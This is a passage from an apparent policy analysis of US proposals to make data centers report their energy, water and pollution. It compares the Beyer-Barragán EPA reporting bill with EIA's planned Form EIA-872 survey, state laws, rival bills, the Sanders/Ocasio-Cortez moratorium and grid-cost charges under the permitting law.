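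Nobody outside the companies knows the true load, so the researchers tried four values. The table adds an emissions estimate for each value, scaled from the published figure of 25.7 million metric tons.

| Average load | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Carbon dioxide (million metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 68 | 21 |
| 58% (central) | 82 | 25.7 |
| 66.3% | 93 | 29 |
| 70% | 99 | 31 |

The table also explains most of the differences between news reports. Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, gives the full range of 68 to 99, but in terawatts instead of terawatt-hours. The journalist Emily Atkin reports emissions of 31 million metric tons, which matches the highest load. The 28.3 million tons in WGAU's story is the central estimate in US short tons.

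The preprint is harder to reconcile with the published study because it gives emissions of 45 million metric tons, with a range of 37 to 54 million, for the same 82 terawatt-hours. The published figure is more believable. In the preprint, natural gas supplies about 38 percent of the electricity and coal supplies 15 percent. At typical rates of 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for gas and 1 kilogram for coal, that mix would emit about 25 million metric tons.

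The preprint seems to have applied the emission rate of fuel-burning plants to all electricity, including nuclear and renewable power. It ranks Oregon, which has a lot of hydroelectric power, second among the states for emissions. In the published results, Oregon's emissions are much smaller, and Virginia, Iowa and Ohio account for half the total, according to Walker (2026), in *Largest data centers in US emit as much carbon as Denmark*. If this explanation is right, an agreed method for converting electricity use into emissions might have prevented the problem, while better electricity data from the companies would not have. This is an argument for the NIST consortium.

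The true national total for large data centers is probably higher than 82 terawatt-hours, because the study left out 272 of the sites it first identified. The Virginia sites in the study used the equivalent of about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state. Fortune reports that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because Dominion does not serve the whole state and the figures cover different years.

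Even so, the study weakens the broadest version of the supporters' claim, because it shows without a new law that large data centers use a lot of power. A small research team estimated the electricity use of 403 sites, to within about 20 percent if its range of loads is right, and put the results on a public map.

The case is much stronger for individual sites. Under the study's assumptions, a 40-megawatt data center might use between 168,000 and 245,000 megawatt-hours a year. The difference would supply about 7,000 homes, and a particular site could easily fall outside the range because the loads are averages for the whole group. The study also could not separate AI from other computing, and its power plant data may miss on-site generation, such as the gas turbines in Memphis. It did not estimate water use, noise or local air pollution. Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, said communities "shouldn't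 need a team of Harvard researchers to analyze satellite images" to understand a site's impact. Satellite images would not be enough to assess most of the impacts on the bill's list.

Not all of these sites would have to report under the bill. Their median capacity was 36 megawatts, so more than half are individually below the threshold. Some would still have to report because they belong to larger campuses, but the bill would not fill other gaps in the researchers' data.

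Estimates of water use also depend on models. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers in the United States could use between 731 billion and 1,125 billion liters a year. That national range is almost no help to a town deciding whether its wells can support a data center.

### Forecasts for 2030

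Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produces the main federal estimates of data center electricity use. It estimated that data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American electricity consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's latest forecast is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which is labeled "2025 Update" but came out in June 2026. In its reference case, data centers would use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of American electricity.

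Smith and colleagues start from the equipment inside data centers rather than from the buildings, as the Harvard study does. They take data on planned shipments of servers and other devices, estimate each device's annual electricity use, and add the electricity used for cooling, which they simulate for different data center types and locations. They then vary one assumption at a time to see how much the total changes.

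| Change to the reference case | Electricity in 2030 (terawatt-hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer installations of equipment | 578 | −71 |
| More specialized graphics chips | 664 | +15 |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 | −59 |
| Higher idle power and utilization of AI servers | 782 | +133 |

Combining these changes with other uncertainties gives a final range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 9.5 to 15.3 percent of the country's electricity. The range is 322 terawatt-hours wide, almost twice what all American data centers used in 2023. Utilities could build unneeded power plants if they plan for the high end, or run short of electricity if they plan for the low end.

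The biggest change in the table comes from how heavily AI servers are used and how much power they draw while idle, both of which operators can already measure. The bill's reports would not necessarily include either figure, but they would include electricity use and capacity, which researchers could use to calculate a site's actual average load and correct their models. This is a good argument for collecting the data, but it does not show that anyone has to publish them site by site. Reports on last year's operations also would not show how many chips companies will install by 2030.

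### Communities that are still deciding

Supporters argue most forcefully when they speak for communities facing new data centers, as Slocum and Garcia both do. The bill fits this part of their argument least well, because planned sites would not have to report.

Reports on a company's existing sites would be an imperfect guide to a new site. Masanet told Congress that new data centers have cooling systems, on-site generation and server racks unlike anything in use two years earlier. Reports would be more useful for campuses that grow in phases, because officials could review the report on the first phase before approving the next.

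Duke University's Nicholas Institute (2025) has suggested the more direct remedy of requiring developers to disclose their expected energy and water use before officials approve construction. Residents would then have a figure while they could still influence the decision. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, a later report to the EPA would show the town, and the next town the company approached, by how much.

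## The case for narrower data collection

Some of the strongest arguments against a broad EPA report come from people who want data centers to disclose more than they do now. They agree that the public lacks good figures, especially on electricity, but they want a different agency to collect a smaller set of them. A short energy survey could start sooner than a report on "the full range of environmental impacts" and would be easier to check. Existing permits and local rules would still cover pollution, noise and waste.

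Other critics question the alarm behind the bill. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, argues in an article on EIA's planned survey that states with many data centers have not had significantly faster increases in electricity rates. The ten states with the most data centers averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with 14.39 cents in the other states. If data centers are not raising household bills, there is less reason to rush a new federal reporting requirement.

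That comparison uses state averages, which can hide a steep rise in one utility's territory and cannot show what prices would have been without the data centers. It also doesn't address effects on a town's wells or the exhaust from a gas turbine. But it is a fair warning to supporters who treat rising electricity bills as settled proof of harm.

### Why the energy statistics agency

EIA can start collecting data under existing law. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires anyone who operates a facility engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the agency the information it prescribes, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) points out in a letter. Trump could veto the reporting bill before January 2029, so relying on existing powers has a large practical advantage.

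The work would also be familiar to EIA, which already surveys how much energy factories use. In May, EIA (2026) proposed to do so through a new annual form, the Annual Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey. Data centers would then be another energy-intensive industry that reports to EIA once a year. Eric Masanet gave Congress similar advice in February. However, the comparison with factories does not rule out reports to EPA, because many factories also report each site's toxic releases to EPA for publication.

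Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favors standardized disclosure, wants Congress to order EIA to collect electricity data from every data center operator. Its proposal is narrower than the Beyer and Barragán bill but equally mandatory. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes that estimates of the energy behind one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. When figures are this uncertain, grid operators have to plan for the worst case, and customers pay for the spare capacity.

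An energy survey can also avoid defining "AI data center", a term the bill leaves unclear. EIA is interested in data centers of every kind, so it would not have to decide how much AI work a data center must do to qualify.

### From the senators' letter to Form EIA-872

On 25 March 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked EIA Administrator Tristan Abbey to make data centers and other very large electricity users report every year. Their Office of Senator Warren letter lists the figures they wanted:

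- hourly, annual and peak electricity use
- the rates that data centers pay, and their deposits and upfront payments
- how far they can cut their demand when the grid is short of power
- the energy used by AI servers compared with ordinary cloud computing
- the cost of grid upgrades and how utilities divide it among customers

This list would do more to explain household bills than anything in the reporting bill, which has no items on rates or grid costs. The senators also recommended that EIA make the information public.

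EIA launched its three voluntary pilot surveys the same day. Two used web questionnaires and the third used in-person interviews. EIA asked each of the 196 companies involved to describe at least one data center, so companies with several sites could choose which to describe.

Abbey replied to the senators on 9 April that the federal clearance for the pilots required them to be voluntary, and that their purpose was to find out which questions produced good data (EIA, 2026). The questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling systems, PUE, servers, and the age and floor area of the buildings. No company would get all of them. A second round in at least three more states was due to finish by 30 September, after which EIA planned to develop a mandatory national survey.

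Senator Warren's office announced this as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), but "secure" was too strong a word. Abbey had written only that EIA "currently" planned such a survey, and had not promised to publish figures for individual sites.

The plan became a formal proposal on 27 November, when EIA published a notice for a new annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every American data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. EIA expects about 1,400 filings a year. Comments are due by 26 January 2027, and EIA would send out the first survey, covering 2026, later that year.

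EIA's threshold is far lower than the bill's, and it would produce more than four filings for each of the roughly 300 sites that the bill now seems likely to cover. EIA's way of grouping buildings is also clearer. A campus would count as one facility if its buildings shared power and cooling systems, according to 蕃新聞's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that summarizes an article from the legal site JD Supra. Shared power and cooling are easier to verify than the bill's "otherwise connected sites".

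Voltgrid News reports that the notice does not state whether companies would have to answer, even though Abbey had said a mandatory survey would follow the pilots. The notice also doesn't list the questions, and describes the survey's scope only as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". That could include cooling equipment but not the water it uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget has to approve the form before EIA can send it out, so the terms could still change.

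Even with those doubts, EIA is well ahead of the bill. If it keeps to its plan, it will collect a full year of national data in 2027. The bill sets no deadline for EPA's rules, and reports might not appear until 2029 or 2030 even if the bill passed early in the next Congress.

### Confidential answers

EIA would publish the results only as totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law limits the use of identifiable answers to statistical work, so EIA could not give a company's form to a regulator or a competitor. This helps accuracy, because operators have less reason to distort figures they know nobody can use against them. They also have less reason to fight the survey in court.

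The same promise makes the survey almost useless to a data center's neighbors. The Vernon data center, which may be too small for the Beyer and Barragán bill to cover, would easily exceed EIA's 1-megawatt threshold once it opened. But nearby business owners would learn nothing about it from the published survey, which would report its electricity use only as part of a national or regional total.

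EIA could release figures for named data centers where the law and the terms of the survey allow it, as it already does for the output and fuel use of individual power plants. Supporters of narrow collection can easily justify giving the work to EIA, but they also have to justify keeping every site's figures secret. That is harder, particularly when Meta publishes electricity use by site and Google publishes water use by site without obvious damage to either company.

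Companies have a case for secrecy, and it is strongest for detailed figures on computing. The Institute for Energy Research cites a report in Wired that the industry treats most details of its energy use as proprietary. A rival could use a site's annual energy use and PUE to quickly estimate how much computing power the company had there. Suppose a site reported 438,000 megawatt-hours for the year and a PUE of 1.25. Dividing the first figure by the second, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives an average computing load of 40 megawatts. If each AI chip and its share of the server drew 1.5 kilowatts, the site would be running about 27,000 chips.

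But the figure would be months old by the time EPA published it, and Epoch AI already makes similar estimates from satellite images and permits. Annual totals would probably reveal little that a determined competitor could not find. Monthly figures or a breakdown by chip type would reveal more.

### Cost and the crypto miners' lawsuit

The objection that reporting costs too much is weaker. EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours a year in total, at $94.94 an hour, which comes to about 8.7 hours and $830 per filing. If a broad EPA report took ten times as long, 300 sites would together spend about $2.5 million a year, which is trivial for companies that build campuses costing billions of dollars each.

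Besides filling in the form, an operator might need to install noise monitors, sample the air near its generators, and track what happens to discarded servers after a recycler collects them. These jobs could easily cost more than the paperwork. Even so, the burden would probably be greater for the agencies than for the companies, because EPA would have to check reports on a dozen subjects without any extra money.

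Keeping a survey narrow does not guarantee that companies will accept it. In January 2024 EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are data centers that run specialized computers to earn digital coins. The survey was about energy, the subject on which EIA has the most experience. EIA used emergency powers, which let it skip the usual public comment period. Laila Kearney of Reuters reports that EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued, complaining that it was rushed and invasive.

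EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) had meanwhile asked for comments on continuing the survey through the ordinary process. Margot Paez, who researches bitcoin's energy use at Georgia Tech and is a fellow at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, told Utility Dive that miners remained wary of EIA's motives. Paez agreed that "a proper study" was necessary but thought EIA was the wrong body to run it, and proposed a university-led survey by Paez's laboratory.

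The episode helps explain why EIA spent most of 2026 on voluntary pilots and has now opened a 60-day comment period. It also suggests that EPA could face lawsuits over much wider questions. EPA would have a firmer legal basis than EIA had in 2024, because Congress would have ordered the reports, but operators could still challenge the details of EPA's rules.

### What utilities and grid operators already know

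Data centers that buy power from the grid have already told their utilities how much they need. The utilities plan power lines around those forecasts and meter the data centers' use every hour. A government that only wants electricity figures could get many of them from a few thousand utilities without sending the data centers a form.

EIA already requires utilities to report their sales and prices each year on Form EIA-861. The form does not yet separate data centers from other customers, but the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December will change that. According to 蕃新聞, the law directs EIA to revise the form to include computing sites in the regular statistics. The Beyer and Barragán bill has not become law.

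Grid regulators want to know about big customers for a different reason. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) recently approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a large-load registry, 蕃新聞 reports. The registry appears to belong to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, so it would not be national. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes grid reliability standards, has also asked FERC to approve standards for computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines.

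In an October filing on PJM, the Energy Department told FERC that continuously tracking whether a project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled "can help assign costs for new generation" to the customers behind it, according to Howland (2026) in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. An annual EPA report on the previous year's operations could not do this, because planners need to know about projects that have not been built yet, which the bill leaves out.

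Utilities know much less about data centers that make their own power. At least 46 data centers with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts are taking this approach, according to a Cleanview analysis that the Institute for Energy Research cites. Most of that capacity must still be in planning or construction, since all the operating data centers in Cleanview's June count came to about 31 gigawatts. If the projects go ahead, a growing share of the industry's electricity will never pass through a utility's meter. Form EIA-872 could capture that electricity if operators have to respond, but a revised Form EIA-861 mostly could not.

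### State reporting laws and proposals

States regulate water, land use and most household electricity rates, so they have a natural claim to some of this information. Their existing laws mostly cover one resource at a time.

Virginia law lets the state's water control board require anyone who withdraws an average of more than 10,000 gallons a day in any month to register that use each year. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) quotes the terms, which cover average and maximum daily withdrawals, the source of the water and the amount of wastewater. The law applies to data centers with their own wells or river intakes, but when a data center buys water from the town, its use is reported only as part of the utility's total.

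A 2025 Minnesota law, HF 16, applies earlier in a project. It lets the state's natural resources department ask a data center developer for estimates of peak daily, peak monthly and average annual water use before the developer applies for a water permit. The department can then judge whether the water source could meet that demand. A yearly total might not reveal a shortfall, because a site that cools with water may use most of it in a few hot weeks.

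Texas concentrated on electricity. Senate Bill 6, also from 2025, requires customers that want 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in the state. Developers often approach several utilities about a single project, and a planner who counts every request can badly overestimate demand. The information is not reported publicly.

More states may follow, as Caltech's list had 17 bills in 15 states as of mid-March 2026. Like the federal proposals, these bills differ on whether the public should see figures for a named site. California's AB 1577, as introduced, would collect monthly energy and water figures from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, but publish them only in anonymous, combined form. It would also give local agencies estimates when a developer applied for a permit. Colorado's SB 26-102 would require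 large new or expanding data centers to report their electricity and water use each year, and a state department would publish a compilation on its website.

State laws can fit local conditions better than a national rule. Water, for example, is scarcer in Colorado than in Michigan. But companies can build in the states that require the least reporting, and researchers cannot add up figures that states define differently. The California bill would at least limit duplication by letting an owner submit a substantially similar report prepared for another government.

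### Rival disclosure bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to collect energy and water figures without asking about every environmental impact. Durbin would start with the states. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, combines disclosure with a tax change. Eugene Vindman, a House Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October and would put EIA in charge, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026).

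| | Beyer and Barragán | Durbin | Warner | Vindman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | EPA | States; EPA and the Energy and Agriculture Departments where a state has no program | States that opt in; otherwise the Energy Department and EPA | EIA |
| Threshold | Above 50 megawatts | 25 megawatts | 25 megawatts | "Large" data centers, in Edwards's account |
| Contents | Energy, water, local pollution, electronic waste, noise and light | Monthly energy and water use, water sources, PUE, WUE, five-year projections | Monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, greenhouse gases, PUE, WUE, backup power, supply contracts | Energy and water use, ownership, costs that could reach other customers, secrecy agreements, union labor, distance from homes and schools |
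| Planned sites | No | Yes | Yes, 180 days before opening | Yes |
| Publicity | Operators' reports, except confidential commercial information | Regional totals; local governments can request site reports | Site reports | EIA would publish "comprehensive information" |
| Penalty | Fine of no set amount if a report is six months overdue | $20,000 a day in the federal program; states set their own | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 for knowing violations | Up to $1 million a day |

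Warner's bill is the strongest counterexample to the idea that broader data collection is better. It covers fewer subjects but fills many of the gaps in the Beyer and Barragán text. Operators would report total greenhouse gas emissions for each site, and the agencies would have 180 days to write their rules. A confidentiality agreement could not stop a utility or an official from giving the government the required information. A knowingly misleading report could bring a fine, as could a missing one.

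Its weak point is timing, because a developer has normally won its permits and put up most of the building by 180 days before opening. Durbin's text applies to anyone "seeking to construct" a large data center, so it should bring in projections sooner, although it sets no exact date.

Durbin also offers a compromise on secrecy. The public would see only regional totals, but the U.S. Senate text would let a town council ask for the report on a particular site. Officials would have the facts for a zoning decision without the company's figures appearing online. Residents who did not trust their council would gain little. The proposal also handles funding better than the reporting bill, because the federal agencies would charge operators enough in fees to cover the cost of running their part of the program.

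Edwards reports that Vindman's maximum fine would also apply to incomplete or misleading filings, which matters more than the size of the fine. The Beyer and Barragán bill has no clear fine for omissions. A penalty of $20,000 a day that covered omissions would be a better incentive than a larger penalty that didn't cover them.

### What an EPA report would add

Some parts of EPA's report are more valuable than others. The table compares the bill's list with what other bodies already collect or plan to collect, excluding the rival bills.

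| Item in the bill | Other sources | What EPA's report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and capacity | Form EIA-872, utilities, PJM's registry | Public figures for operators, and for sites if EPA required them |
| On-site generation and backup power | Form EIA-872, probably; state air permits | A yearly public account of how much power they supplied |
| PUE and performance per watt | Form EIA-872, probably; some company reports | Public figures from every operator above the threshold |
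| Energy reuse and carbon intensity per task | Occasional company reports | Mostly new information |
| Water consumption and intensity | A few states and companies | National coverage of large sites |
| Local air and water pollution | Permits and monitoring records | Figures in one place, under one method |
| Electronic waste | Company sustainability reports | Mostly new information |
| Noise and light | Local permits and complaints | Mostly new information |

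EPA's report would add very little to national electricity statistics. EIA's survey would include many more sites, would probably arrive years earlier and would not depend on the definition of AI, so it would be more useful to researchers who want to correct their forecasts for 2030. EPA's contribution on electricity would be public disclosure, which would be very useful to the data centers' neighbors, though it would hardly help forecasters.

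The bill would, however, fill a large gap in data on water. EIA asked about cooling systems in its pilots and might add water to the final form, but it has not promised to. A state such as Virginia can miss a data center that buys its water from the local utility. Warner's version would fill the gap better, because it covers monthly amounts and the source of the water, while the Barragán and Beyer bill has only a phrase about "consumption and intensity".

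Air pollution shows why an energy survey cannot replace an environmental one. The Institute for Energy Research notes that Meta has contracted for 813 modular generators at its data center in El Paso, Texas. EIA could record how much electricity they made, but people living downwind could not learn from that how much nitrogen oxide the generators emitted. The site's air permits would help because they limit emissions, but actual emissions in a given year can be much lower than the limit, or higher if something goes wrong.

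EPA may be able to collect some of this information without the bill. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 letter in which eight members of Congress urged EPA to require disclosure from cryptocurrency mines under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which already lets the agency demand information. EPA could try the same with data centers. But section 114 concerns air pollution, so it would be a poor basis for questions about water, noise or old servers, and an administration that dislikes the reports could choose not to request them.

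EIA is least likely to collect data on noise, light and electronic waste, and a national form looks least useful for these items. A resident who cannot sleep needs a measurement at the property line and a local official with the power to act on it. An annual summary in an EPA database might help the next town negotiate a noise limit, but it would be slow to help the resident's own town. Electronic waste suits a national report better than noise or light does, because the servers leave the site and no local government can track them.

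If both the bill and Form EIA-872 went ahead, operators would have to report some of the same figures twice. EPA could not publish the electricity data that EIA had collected in confidence, so an operator would have to report a site's power use to both agencies. The two agencies could agree on definitions so that the operator would only have to calculate the figure once. The bill would require EPA to consult the Energy Department, which includes EIA, but it does not name EIA itself.

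## The case for controls and charges instead of reports

A company could report accurately under the Beyer and Barragán bill every year while its water use doubled. Critics who want limits on data centers, or at least charges, care more about this than about which agency collects the figures. In *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*, Portuondo (2026) quotes Jim Walsh, policy director of Food & Water Watch, as saying that Congress needs a "comprehensive framework". Walsh wants to begin by "stopping other projects from going forward".

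These critics can make their case without exact figures. Even Muller's lowest estimate of the damage from data centers' pollution is $10 billion a year. In Memphis, gas turbines ran without air permits, which required enforcement, and another year of data would have added little. Waiting for reports would also delay action, since EPA might not publish any until 2029 or 2030. By then, many of the 305 campuses that Cleanview counted as under construction will be running.

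### A national pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the most drastic proposal on 25 March 2026, a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers across the country. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That gave it ten backers in the House, while the much milder reporting bill had six.

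The U.S. Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The 49.5-megawatt site in Vernon, which may escape the reporting bill, would probably have to stop construction. The moratorium also bans "upgrading" existing sites but does not define the word, so it might stop an operator from installing a cooling system that uses less water.

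The pause would have no end date. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses
- new AI data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject them
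- they receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. If Congress set strict limits on data centers' water use and pollution but could not agree on how to share AI's wealth, the ban would continue. That makes the bill a poor fit for the environmental problem alone, but *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, describes a broader aim, "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The long list of conditions would also give technology companies a strong reason to help pass regulation, because they could not build data centers until it passed.

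AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged in March that the moratorium bill was unlikely to advance. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported polling in which 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent last year. But people who oppose one near their home may not want to ban them everywhere. Democrats also disagree about a ban. Representative Frank Pallone, who leads the Democrats on Energy and Commerce, is open to a moratorium if Congress cannot pass other safeguards. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, told E&E News, in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, that a moratorium would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards".

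That is a strong objection to state and local bans. Under a national ban, companies would have to go abroad, and the Sanders bill tries to prevent this by blocking exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export ban would work only on hardware that the United States can control.

The moratorium bill also has a reporting section, which is stronger in several ways than the one in the reporting bill.

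| | Beyer and Barragán bill | Moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Figures for each site | Not expressly required | Required |
| Greenhouse gases | Carbon intensity per task | Emissions on and off the site |
| Who writes the reports | Operators, for EPA | The Energy Department |
| Means of getting the facts | Correction requests and a limited fine | Subpoenas, inspections, written questions and conditions on future permits |
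| Exception for confidential business information | Yes | None in the text |

### Permission before construction

Ed Markey, the reporting bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, has also drafted the Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act, which would impose controls short of a ban. Some details in the draft are still blank, including the distance from a site within which noise and light would count.

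Under the U.S. Senate text, a company could not start building a data center above 50 megawatts until the Federal Communications Commission certified that construction would not harm the public interest. The commission is an odd choice because it regulates phone, broadcasting and internet companies. It would have to consult EPA and many state and local bodies on air and water quality, water supply, noise, electricity costs, wildlife and jobs. Every two years it would invite public comments and check whether the site still met the standard, and it could fine a company whose site did not.

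The certificate would fill the reporting bill's biggest gap, because it would apply while a site was still being planned. But the draft sets no deadline for the commission's decision, so a developer could wait for years. Unlike the reporting bill, the draft authorizes funding of $850 million a year for five years, mostly for community grants and pollution monitoring.

The draft's electricity rules are even stricter. Data centers would pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they needed, and agree to cut or shift their use when the grid was under strain. Those on high-voltage lines would also have to cover their entire peak demand through new renewable power and storage, payments into a clean energy fund, or improvements that let existing lines carry more. Sites already connected would have to cover 40 percent of theirs by 2030 and 70 percent by 2035.

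Markey has not settled whether companies would match their use with renewable power hour by hour or day by day. Daily matching would let a data center buy extra solar power at noon and run on gas all night, while under hourly matching it would need batteries, wind or another renewable source after dark.

Other proposals concern federal land, where the government already decides who may build. In June the Bureau of Land Management approved a 167-megawatt data center in Boulder City, Nevada, without environmental review or public participation, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada*. The center and a Sierra Club chapter have appealed. News From The States reports that the developer had first proposed a site on neighboring city land, but the city's planning commission voted in May not to recommend it. The developer withdrew the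 city application after the bureau changed the developer's right-of-way to allow a data center on the federal parcel.

Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, has proposed a bill on environmental review for data centers on federal land. In a July letter to the bureau, she asked whether it would hold public hearings before letting the Boulder City project proceed. An environmental review is also a kind of report, and federal law does not normally require an agency to choose the least harmful option after reading one. But a review comes before the decision, unlike an annual report to EPA, and would have given Boulder City residents a forecast to challenge.

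A bill from Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, would remove the bureau's discretion. Her office's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026) describes a permanent ban on large AI data centers on federal land, including military bases, and the removal of any already there. In *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, the research group AI Now Institute proposes also banning the power plants and pipelines that serve them. Neither ban would affect many data centers, because the Boulder City project is the first the government has approved on public land and the rest of the industry builds elsewhere.

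### Charging for the grid

Bills about cost have won much more support than bans or certificates. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million power line for a new data center and spreads the cost across all its customers in proportion to their use. If the data center uses a tenth of the electricity, it pays $10 million and everyone else pays $90 million. These bills aim to make the data center pay the full $100 million.

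The Ratepayer Protection Act would leave that choice to the states. It would amend a 1978 utility law to require state regulators to consider making large customers pay for all the new power plants and grid upgrades they need. Regulators could still reject the idea, as Portuondo points out. The original bill applied to customers drawing at least 100 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026), though a House committee later narrowed the bill.

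The bill would put into law parts of a pledge that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed in March at Trump's urging. TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced* notes that the pledge was voluntary and gave little detail on what the companies would pay for. Google and Microsoft endorsed the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to cost them much more than they had already promised. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, supported the bill as "a good first step" but wanted a stronger requirement to pay.

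The House passed the energy-cost bill 417 to 3 on 16 September, CBS News reported in *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Heinrich blocked a Republican-led attempt to pass it in the Senate the next day because the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. He preferred to work through FERC, the federal regulator of interstate power markets. The tradeoff, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*, is that his bill covered only transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, while the House bill covered more kinds of cost.

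Congress addressed data center charges at the federal level in BAAJA, the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December. Utilities must charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). Federal regulators must also make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need, according to a summary from Heinrich's office cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

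Goggin and colleagues estimated before the law passed that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission over a decade, $35 billion more than under existing policy. That extra $3.5 billion a year would save each household about $27 a year if households received all of it, but businesses will take a share. The actual amount will depend on how FERC implements the law, and Geman (2026), in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, expects companies to lobby over those payments.

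Energy Secretary Chris Wright has promised much more, telling reporters that developers must ensure that electricity prices do not rise in the surrounding community, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). A transmission charge cannot guarantee that, because a large new customer can also push up the market price of power, which its neighbors pay too. The law has further protections in a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", but Goggin and colleagues describe these as policies that states could adopt, so they may not protect customers everywhere.

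These charges also do almost nothing to reduce the environmental damage. Muller's central estimate of that damage is $25 billion a year, about seven times the extra transmission payments, and the payments depend on use of the grid, not on pollution. A badly designed cost rule can make pollution worse. The *GRID Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require data centers to get all their power, including backup power, from off-grid sources. That would keep their power costs off other customers' bills, but many would probably burn gas on site and pollute the air nearby.

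### Why environmental groups split over the permitting law

Supporters of the permitting law argue that a better grid would reduce the need for gas. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) says that a transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with under three for a gas pipeline. The country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year for a clean grid and built only about 300 in 2024. Developers who cannot wait have proposed about 90 gigawatts of power plants at their own data centers. Faster permits for power lines could bring some of these developers back to the grid, although higher transmission charges would discourage them from returning.

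Even groups that fought the law call its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals, according to *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026). They objected because Congress, in return, limited lawsuits over permits and restricted reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, the main federal law on environmental review. The opponents included the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and the League of Conservation Voters. Critics also said that the law weakened the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews.

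The two sides also disagree about the law's protection for permits that agencies have already issued. Renewable energy companies wanted it because the Trump administration had obstructed their projects. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* that opponents fear the law will also lock in the administration's decisions on federal land. The same protection could make it harder for a later president to undo an approval like the one in Boulder City.

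Data centers were partly a campaign theme in the fight over the bill. Within hours of its release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript cited by Heatmap. Heatmap also rejects some supporters' claim that the law would not help data centers at all. Both sides are partly right, because the law makes data centers pay more for the grid but also makes it easier to build the lines and pipelines that supply them.

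### Why some groups want reports as well

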